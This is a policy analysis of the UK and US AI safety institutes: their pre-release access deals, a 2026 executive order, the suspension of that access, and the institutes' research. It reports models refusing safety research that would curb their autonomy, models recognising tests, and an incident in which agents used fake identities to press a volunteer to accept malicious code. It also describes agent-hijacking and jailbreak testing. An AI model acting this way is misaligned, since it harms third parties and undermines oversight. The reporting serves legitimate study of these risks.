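In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) access to major new models before and after their public release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include other frontier developers.

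Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI on 5 May 2026, about 20 months after the first such agreements. CAISI also renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

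Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials who specialise in AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which is useful when the test contains secrets. For example, an expert judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon may need to compare its answers with classified designs, and could not do that on a company's ordinary servers.

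AISI's arrangements are similar, but the British government says little about who takes part. In January 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. This protects companies' launch plans, but it also means outsiders may not notice when a developer stops cooperating.

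AISI cannot delay a release or require a developer to fix the weaknesses it finds. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, one member said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5, including some that might let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch. One purpose of testing early is to give developers time to fix such weaknesses before release.

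### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos had unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several departments to develop classified benchmarks for models' hacking abilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

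The order also called for a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model next. These partners might be banks or power companies that want to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers have a similar model.

If a developer hands over a covered model on 1 March and the review takes the full 30 days, trusted partners would get the model on 31 March. The public would get it later, on a date the order doesn't specify. A full review would last about 21 working days, which just meets the EU code's minimum of 20 and is about four times as long as outside testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

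The benchmarks cover only hacking, so a model that often deceived its users but was a mediocre hacker could fall below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a wider shift in federal policy away from safety, such as aligning models with human values, and towards security.

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and went through it with companies on 4 August, but they did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of its contents, based on accounts from people briefed at the meetings. The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. The government would keep the models in high-security environments and log who used them, and officials from several agencies would review them. The White House encouraged companies to submit models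 as close to release as possible.

The results of testing a nearly finished model apply to what the public will get. But testing this late leaves little time to fix serious problems, and the government learns nothing from it about the months when the developer may already have been using the model internally.

The framework excludes open-weight models. An open model with similar hacking abilities may appear within months of a reviewed one. The process can therefore give American defenders only a short head start.

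CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House still had not published the framework. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

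| | AISI's agreements | CAISI's agreements | Framework under the 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Leading developers that choose to take part | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Developers of closed models above a classified threshold that choose to take part |
| Timing | Before release | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
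| Subject of the tests | Dangerous abilities, safeguards and behaviour | Mainly abilities relevant to national security | Hacking |
| Results | AISI publishes some | CAISI used to publish some | Government may share them with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Formal power to delay a release | None | None | None |

### How voluntary is the American review?

The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary. The decision had apparently followed Amazon's report of a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards), and the department had not relied on a formal test or agreed threshold.

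On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events made the framework voluntary "in name only". The think tank is a liberal critic of the administration, and it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But its account of the incentives is convincing, because a developer that has just seen the government take a rival's product off the market will think carefully before refusing a request.

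This informal pressure has some of the disadvantages of compulsion without the protections that a statute could provide, such as published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. It could also make developers less frank with testers, because they can't know how the government will use a bad result.

### The suspension of autumn 2026

American policy affected AISI's access to models that September. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Anthropic said only a group of US organisations could use the model, Mythos 5.1. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions, Andy Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

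On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy. Anthropic said it was working with the government to expand access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

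A senior American official gave two reasons. The administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and the developers were "American companies". The second reason amounts to a claim that the US should get access first. The security argument has some force, since every additional organisation with access is another possible source of leaks, but it is a weak reason to delay AISI's access, because AISI works for a close ally whose own banks and hospitals run much of the same software.

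The British government justified testing by arguing that it could not protect the public from systems it did not understand. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that defending against new threats and responding to failures "starts with understanding what we are in fact dealing with".

By 11 October the US had reversed the policy, and developers could again share models with AISI before release. The Telegraph reported the change, and the Straits Times carried Reuters' account of it in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The administration and the two companies did not immediately answer Reuters' questions.

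Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. For Mythos 5.1 it lasted at least a month, because Anthropic had already withheld that model by early September. They conclude that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

The day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan promised in his speech that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that ministers were planning some changes to legislation and a new incident response system. But AISI did not gain a right of access that autumn. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of such a right among the gaps in British law, along with the absence of any power to halt a model's deployment.

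### Would compulsory access work better?

Voluntary agreements are quick to make and easy to change, so AISI could start testing without waiting for an act of Parliament. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that developers could share models with CAISI a few weeks before release under existing law. It warns that a compulsory checkpoint would become a political tool for whichever administration controlled it. The events of June make this warning more plausible, although they happened without a compulsory system.

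Developers may also tell the institutes more when testing is voluntary. They have disclosed known weaknesses in their filters, which they might not do if the testers could block a launch. A law can require a company to provide an interface, but it can hardly make an engineer mention that the results are misleading. NASA's reporting scheme for pilots works on the same principle. Nobody has measured how much more developers disclose because the AI institutes lack power over them, so this argument rests mostly on analogy.

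The drawbacks are better documented. A developer can decline to take part, and it has the most reason to withdraw when it expects an embarrassing result. The Congressional Research Service notes that the American framework could also miss risks if officials define covered models narrowly or the review is too short. The autumn suspension showed that a third party can interrupt the arrangement even when both the tester and the developer want it to continue.

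A bill from US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the Energy Department to run mandatory evaluations of advanced AI systems, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The president probably could not impose a similar scheme without Congress. Just Security, a law and policy website, argues that a permit system would need a statutory basis, which the executive order does not invoke, and that courts would otherwise quickly block it.

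A British law would face a different difficulty because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out, most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and outside the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could make AISI's access a condition of selling a model in Britain. But if the White House then asked Anthropic to withhold a model, the company might postpone its British launch. The law would give Anthropic a commercial reason to argue with Washington, which would help but would not guarantee access.

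One compromise would be to give the research institute a legal right of access and leave release decisions to a separate regulator. In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when harm occurred, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

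Such a separation would do less to preserve candour in AI than in aviation. An anonymous report to NASA could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but there are so few frontier developers that a regulator could easily guess whose model a report described. Developers would probably still need some protection for problems they disclosed voluntarily. Even so, a legal right of access looks like the better long-term basis for public testing, because voluntary access can fail just when a model is most worrying. Parliament could keep most of the advantages of the voluntary agreements by letting AISI and each developer settle the technical details themselves.

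### Should the NSA set the standard and apply it?

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the engineer Mingyan Liu criticises the American order for giving the NSA director the power to both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. If the standard contains a mistake, no outside body with the relevant expertise could catch it.

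Under the order, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security help develop the benchmarks, and the director must consult other officials. The order's wording is unclear about whether the director determines the threshold, the status of each model, or both. But all the participants are government officials working in secret, so the criticism applies on any of these readings.

The NSA has another potential conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign computer systems and protects American ones, so a model that is good at hacking may be useful to it. Three days after signing the order, Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA may therefore be assessing the danger of a product it also wants to use, a conflict much like the Atomic Energy Commission's.

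Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by MITRE. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

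This would be a good way to catch technical errors, but it would protect less against political pressure, because several of these centres depend on the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. This reform would be simpler and perhaps more valuable, since early access to a leading model is worth a great deal to a company and outsiders can't tell how firms qualify for it.

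### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons to keep hacking benchmarks secret. A realistic benchmark may include software flaws that nobody has fixed, and publishing it would reveal them to attackers. Developers could also train their models on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make the scores a poor measure of the models' real ability. Thieves might also use published results to choose which models to steal.

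Only some of these dangers call for classification. An independent body can keep test questions away from developers by storing them privately, without making it a crime to discuss the results. The drawback of classification is that few people may see the material. The LessWrong post mentioned above includes the objection that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance. An engineer who can't see how a model failed will struggle to fix the cause.

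These reasons don't justify keeping the framework itself secret, because its rules about who may apply and how long a review lasts would not help a hacker. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which is a weak reason for withholding the framework.

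Keeping the terms of testing private could give some developers an advantage over their competitors. The White House invited the largest developers to its August meeting, and firms that were not there would have to decide whether to join a process whose terms they had not seen. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' fears that the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition from the left and right was asking for the terms to be published.

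A secret threshold also can't guide research the way public standards have. Makers of wind-shear radars and catalytic converters knew what their devices had to achieve, and even the NSA's Orange Book was public. Developers who don't know which hacking abilities the government considers too dangerous can't tell whether a new safeguard brings a model below the threshold. The government can share its assessments with developers, but university researchers and small firms may never learn what the threshold is.

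### What classified tests add to research

Classified testing can make a model safer if the testers explain its weaknesses to the developer. The government also learns how quickly the danger is growing, and its staff become better testers with each model.

Other researchers see little of this testing. They can't repeat a test they haven't seen, or check whether a low score came from a safe model or a badly designed task. They can't tell from CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations how many found something serious. If an agency publishes only a few results, outsiders can't tell whether it picked the alarming ones or the reassuring ones. Public hearings exposed government scientists' doubts about reactor cooling models, but there will be no such hearings for a classified AI benchmark.

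Testers could publish a good deal without helping attackers. They could describe the method using harmless examples, and report how many attempts they made, how long each attempt lasted, what access they had and how often their automated graders were wrong. They could release more detailed results for older models once open-weight models had reached the same level, because anyone could then repeat the tests.

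AISI has shown that some of this is practical. In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos, AISI published an evaluation showing that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Other governments then asked to learn from AISI's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), and Britain planned to publish advice on good evaluation practice that July. American officials could do something similar without a new law, since the order already lets them share their assessments with researchers.

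## What have the institutes' own researchers produced?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) shared its test results mainly with the British government and AI companies until December 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The trends report, published that month, and AISI's research papers now give outsiders enough information to judge it as a research body, but CAISI has published less.

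### The *Frontier AI Trends Report*

The report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. In most tests, the AI Security Institute gave each model each task ten times, and in biology and chemistry it compared the scores with those of human experts. Experts with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on open-ended biology questions. The best models overtook them in 2024 and later scored up to about 61%. In hacking, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and about half of them two years later.

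A model can answer exam questions well without helping anyone do something dangerous. AISI therefore also ran uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who don't. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a laboratory procedure with viruses, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the group with a model would have. The model clearly helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 2.8 to 7.9, which in the same example means that between 24% and 47% of the group with a model would have succeeded.

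The report estimates the uncertainty in a model's average score from how much its success rate varies between tasks:

SE = s / √n

Here SE is the standard error, s is the standard deviation of the success rates, and n is the number of tasks. With 100 tasks and an s of 0.4, the standard error is 0.04, or four percentage points. This treats the tasks as independent. If they were 25 groups of four nearly identical tasks, the standard error would be closer to 0.4/√25, or eight percentage points. AISI warns readers not to overinterpret small differences between scores.

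The scores also depend on how hard the testers try. In one case, two weeks of improvements to the software that gives a model its tools and instructions raised the model's success rate on hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. AISI says the report may understate what the models can do because it often couldn't fine-tune them.

Outsiders can't repeat much of this work because the report omits which model got which score and the details of the most dangerous tasks. The report is valuable mainly because one team tested many companies' models over two years, which no developer could easily have done with its rivals' unreleased systems.

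### Experiments on political persuasion

AISI's first paper in *Science* reports experiments with more than 76,000 people, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with a political statement, had them discuss it with a model that was trying to change their minds, and then asked again. They compared the changes with those in a control group. Beaumont (2025), AISI's director at the time, lists the paper among the institute's main achievements in *Our 2025 year in review*.

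Larger models were more persuasive, but how researchers trained and instructed a model mattered more. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and small open models trained this way could rival much larger commercial ones. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but it also made the models' claims less accurate.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to models and instructions, so these comparisons are fairly strong evidence. The experiments are weaker evidence about real election campaigns, because participants had agreed to take part and an ordinary voter can close the window. Still, the experiments suggest that rules covering only the largest models would miss some of the most persuasive ones.

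### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI tests models' hacking ability partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack without help. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI cautioned that this range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI planned to build ranges with better defences.

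The hardest of these so far is Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weakness in earlier ranges for models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find its own way through the network.

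Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so twelve straight successes don't mean that a model will always succeed. But the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, is far too large to be luck.

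The models started with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, like an intruder who already had a foothold, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). This mistake makes the result harder to interpret. The range had automated defences but no security staff watching it, and it was smaller than most company networks. The test is therefore good evidence that the models can move through a fairly secure network once inside, but weaker evidence that they could break in from outside or avoid detection. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

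The institute had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult much longer. Both Astra models succeeded every time, so the success rate can no longer show which is better, although time and cost still can. Evaluators will have to keep building harder tests, and five months is a long time to spend building one when models improve this quickly.

The result reached people outside AI research almost immediately. NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI was changing the risks for all organisations.

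### Would a model sabotage safety research?

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) examines models' tendencies rather than their abilities. A model can be good at hacking and still have no tendency to attack anyone. The researchers gave models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and looked for signs that the models were sabotaging safety research. A model that tends to resist human oversight might, for example, put a subtle mistake into an experiment on how to oversee it.

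The study found initial evidence that the early version of Opus 4.5 did not have this tendency, but models often refused to help with research that would reduce their autonomy or contribute to their own training. Open refusal is much easier to notice than sabotage, but it could still be a nuisance to a safety team that relies on AI assistants.

The researchers also checked whether the models could tell that they were being tested. The models could hardly distinguish records of their ordinary programming work in AISI's test software from records of real use. But when asked directly, both Opus 4.5 and the earlier Sonnet 4.5 could tell the sabotage tests from real use, probably because of the scenarios rather than the software. This makes the result less reassuring. The problem remained a year later, when GPT-6.2 Astra recognised most of AISI's disguised tests.

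The AI Security Institute (AISI) got clearer evidence of misbehaviour by accident. In July 2026 its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents in 10 of 122 runs had taken action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

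Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs. That rate (21%) should not be read as the model's general rate of misbehaviour. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and messages online that later agents found and used. AISI had also deliberately turned off the developers' cyber filters and allowed internet access. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules.

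The AI Security Institute admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved. It promised to monitor tests as they happen and to require a reason for connecting a test to the internet. The Zero Energy tests that autumn had no internet access.

### Inspect and how it works

AISI's most widely used product may be Inspect, a free, open-source testing framework that the institute released in May 2024. It lets researchers build evaluations from standard parts instead of writing every part themselves.

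An evaluation in Inspect is called a task, and it combines a set of problems with a solver and a scorer. The solver controls how the model works on each problem. It may send a question and collect the answer, or let the model use tools over many steps. The scorer determines whether the model succeeded, for example by comparing its answer with the correct one or having a second model grade it.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can find a password on a simulated computer. The set of problems contains the instructions and the correct password. The solver lets the model type up to 50 commands, and the scorer checks whether the model's final answer contains the password. The researcher can run the same task on another model by changing one setting, or replace the solver with one that allows 200 commands to see whether the model does better.

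A bad scorer can still produce wrong results in a standard framework. If a model really succeeds in 10% of attempts, and the scorer also passes 5% of the failures, the reported success rate will be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14.5%. Inspect keeps a record of each attempt, so people can read a sample and look for such errors.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the US. Since they could choose other software, their choice is fairly good evidence of its quality. Using the same software also makes results easier to repeat, because one team can send another the task itself instead of a description. The main risk is that an error in a widely used task could affect many teams' results.

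### CAISI's measurements and joint testing

The American institute did some of its most useful published work on agent hijacking, in which an agent reads an email or web page containing hidden instructions and follows them instead of its user's. In January 2025, the institute reported tests on a public set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, using an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 81% for new attacks that the institute's testers developed for this model. A developer that tested only against known attacks would have thought its agent was far safer than it was.

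The researchers also repeated some attacks 25 times, and average success rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each independent attempt, almost certainly at least one of the 25 attempts would have worked. The 80% figure suggests that the agent resisted some attacks nearly every time and others only occasionally. Testers who try each attack once and report only the average would miss this difference, which matters because a real attacker can keep trying.

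In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the leading American ones to follow malicious instructions. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their published weights, so the results may not apply to finished products, to which companies may add protections. The comparison is still useful to anyone planning to build an agent from the downloaded weights.

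Joint tests by several countries have mostly checked whether the measurements work. In 2025, institutes in the international network published *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, a study led by Singapore. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The tests covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. People and AI models both graded the answers.

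Both the safeguards and the reliability of the AI graders varied between languages. An English-speaking team could easily have missed both problems. The exercise was a good use of an international network because each institute could check the wording and grading in a language its own staff knew. But it used open models, so it didn't show whether the institutes could share access to unreleased ones.

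### What developers did with the findings

In July 2025, CAISI's researchers found two new security vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said in September that it had fixed them within one business day of receiving the report. This case is among the clearest evidence available because OpenAI itself confirmed both the vulnerabilities and the fix.

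OpenAI said in the same account that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Beaumont writes that AISI's work on such safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the annual report of AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also says that the institute found dozens through pre-deployment testing. It would be more useful to know how many were serious and how many the companies fixed.

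Counts can also measure very different things. Beaumont says a project with the security company Gray Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities. The project was a public competition in which people tried 1.8 million times to make AI agents break their rules, and the figure roughly matches the number of successful attempts. Many of these may have exploited the same weakness.

In the AI Security Institute's analysis of the competition, differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well agents resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). Developers therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be more secure.

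Safeguards have improved where companies worked on them. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to get past one system's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get past those of another system released six months later. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AISI's reports, because the developers were also testing and strengthening their own safeguards.

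Zero Energy is similarly hard to interpret. According to Thesis9, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter cyber safeguards after AISI's test. The test ended on 13 November, four days before OpenAI published its own safety report on the model, so the company may well have planned the safeguards before it saw the results.

The AI Security Institute has also used this kind of test on its own research platform. Over two weeks, its staff had frontier models search a test version of the platform for security faults. The institute found and fixed several real ones.

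### How AISI recruits, and what it loses when people leave

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. It now has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its job advertisements have offered technical staff up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but well below what a leading AI developer can pay.

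The AI Security Institute makes up for some of the difference with large computing resources, early access to the best models and a structure that it compares to a start-up's. Few other places let people test several companies' unreleased models. The suspension of access in autumn 2026 therefore threatened AISI's recruitment as well as its tests.

A staff of over 100 is small for the work AISI does. It tested 30 systems in two years, or about one every three and a half weeks, often in several areas at once and on a developer's launch schedule. The same few specialists also have to design new tests, write papers and brief ministers. More money can't quickly solve this, because few people are experts in both frontier models and a field such as virology, and some posts require security clearance. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff AISI's most critical asset and warn against overstretching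 them with new duties.

Losing senior staff hurts an institute like AISI. Jade Leung, who had been chief technology officer since 2024 and helped build the research programme, stepped back from the full-time post at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She also gave up her job as the prime minister's adviser on AI, but she stayed on as AISI's vice-chair, so the institute kept some of her knowledge. It lost her full-time leadership in the same weeks that the White House was holding up the institute's access to new models.

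The directors have changed too. Beaumont had been director for only a few months at the end of 2025, and by November 2026 Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were signing letters as directors. Much of AISI's access depends on developers trusting particular people, and a new director has to rebuild that trust. The American institute lost its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, in February 2025 and now has no permanent head.

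### Did the new names change the research?

When the British government renamed its institute on 14 February 2025, it said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a team to study criminal misuse. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems.

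Critics say this narrowed the research. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes AISI's mandate as shifting twice in 15 months, away from broad safety and towards national security. But Beaumont calls the new mandate "clearer" and "more focused". The published work allows a rough comparison.

| | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Tests of hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomy; Inspect | Further tests in the same areas; studies of persuasion, emotional dependence, corrupted training data and sabotage by models |
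| CAISI | Tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release; agent hijacking | Security faults in American products; comparisons of Chinese and American models |

AISI's work was already largely about security when it published its first technical results in May 2024. After the renaming, it continued to study wider social effects. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, includes a survey in which 33% of 2,028 people in the UK said they had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year.

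The critics are right about some subjects. The report's chapter on society covers politics, emotional dependence and critical infrastructure, but has no tests of whether models discriminate against particular groups. Research also takes time to publish, so some of the broad work that appeared in 2025 may have started under the old remit. The effect of the change in remit on newer projects could take another year or two to appear.

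The narrowing is clearer in the US. CAISI's comparison of American models with DeepSeek's measured their security, their ability and how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. Lutnick presented the results as evidence of American superiority. Measuring political bias in a foreign model is legitimate research, but if an agency looks harder for faults in foreign models than in American ones, its results aren't a fair comparison of their safety.

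Defenders of the new names argue that a security mission helped the institutes keep their money and access. The timing gives this some support. The British government signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic on the day it renamed AISI, and Google DeepMind expanded its research partnership with the institute later that year. CAISI survived under an administration hostile to much of the previous administration's AI policy, and has since signed agreements with three more developers.

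Both institutes tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, before they were renamed. The British government had committed £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became AISI, and AISI had most of what it needed before its name changed. The new name probably helped protect the American institute, CAISI, from closure, but its budget is still small despite its security mission.

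## How do public money and computing reach outside researchers?

AISI's staff can study only a few of the open problems in technical safety research. Many of these problems need mathematicians, economists or cognitive scientists who would be unlikely to apply for a civil service job. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds such researchers to work on alignment where they already work.

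### The Alignment Project

The fund opened with just over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists its first backers, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, British research funders, philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (Amazon's cloud computing business). By February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and several others had joined, and the total had passed £27 million.

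The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and funded 60 of those, or 59%. The overall success rate was at most 7.5%.

Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The average was £450,000 if the full £27 million is divided among 60 grants, but that total may include computing credits, of which AWS had offered up to £5 million. If it includes the full £5 million, the remaining £22 million in cash averages about £367,000 per grant.

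A low success rate is weak evidence that good research went unfunded, because the short first form made it easy to submit speculative applications. The 41 shortlisted projects that AISI turned down are better evidence, since its reviewers had considered them worth developing. At the average of £450,000 per project, funding them would have cost about £18 million more.

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes how proposals were selected. Reviewers judged each proposal on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity, and it had to pass on all five. The institute then gave each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, one of its scientists, who spent several weeks helping to improve the plan and budget. A separate panel assessed the final version.

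Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and AISI planned to announce the shortlist about a week later, which left little time to consider 800 ideas from a dozen disciplines. AISI announced the winners in February 2026, nearly seven months after the launch. Applicants who missed the shortlist got no individual feedback.

### What a grant includes

Grantees could also get cloud computing, credits for using commercial models, and regular advice. Reporting typically included a monthly call with the research sponsor, who could also discuss ideas and problems as they came up. This advice is useful to an economist or pure mathematician new to alignment, who could otherwise easily spend a year on a question that others have already answered.

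If AWS's £5 million were shared equally among the 60 projects, each would get about £83,000. At an assumed £3 an hour for a high-end AI chip, that would pay for about 27,800 chip-hours, enough to run eight chips continuously for almost five months. A team could do a lot of work on a 7-billion-parameter model with that, but it would struggle to study the largest open-weight models, because eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each hold only about 1.1 terabytes, little more than half of what a trillion-parameter model needs.

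Companies could also apply, but they might receive venture capital in exchange for a share of the business instead of a grant. Venture capital suits a company with a product to sell, such as a monitoring tool, better than a team working on mathematical proofs.

Some of the terms favoured established groups. AISI normally paid monthly in arrears, after grantees had reported on agreed milestones, which a university can manage more easily than a new non-profit with no savings. The projects were also short. AISI recommended four to six months for those it funded directly and six to 24 months for the programme as a whole. At an information session, applicants pointed out that hiring a researcher could use up much of that time. AISI replied that they could include recruitment in their timetable, but teams already staffed still had a clear advantage. The grants could fund PhD students' work on a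 project but not a full four-year doctorate.

### Two of the funded projects

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI. Ordinary language models learn from web text that mixes facts with opinions and lies. Scientist AI would keep track of where each statement came from and how far to trust it. For example, it would treat "this pill cures colds" as an advertiser's claim, not as a fact.

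The system has two main components, one that proposes explanations and one that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the argument. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, so that it assesses claims without pursuing goals of its own. Without such goals, it should be less likely to deceive people. The readable exchange is a weaker protection because a model's written reasoning can be misleading.

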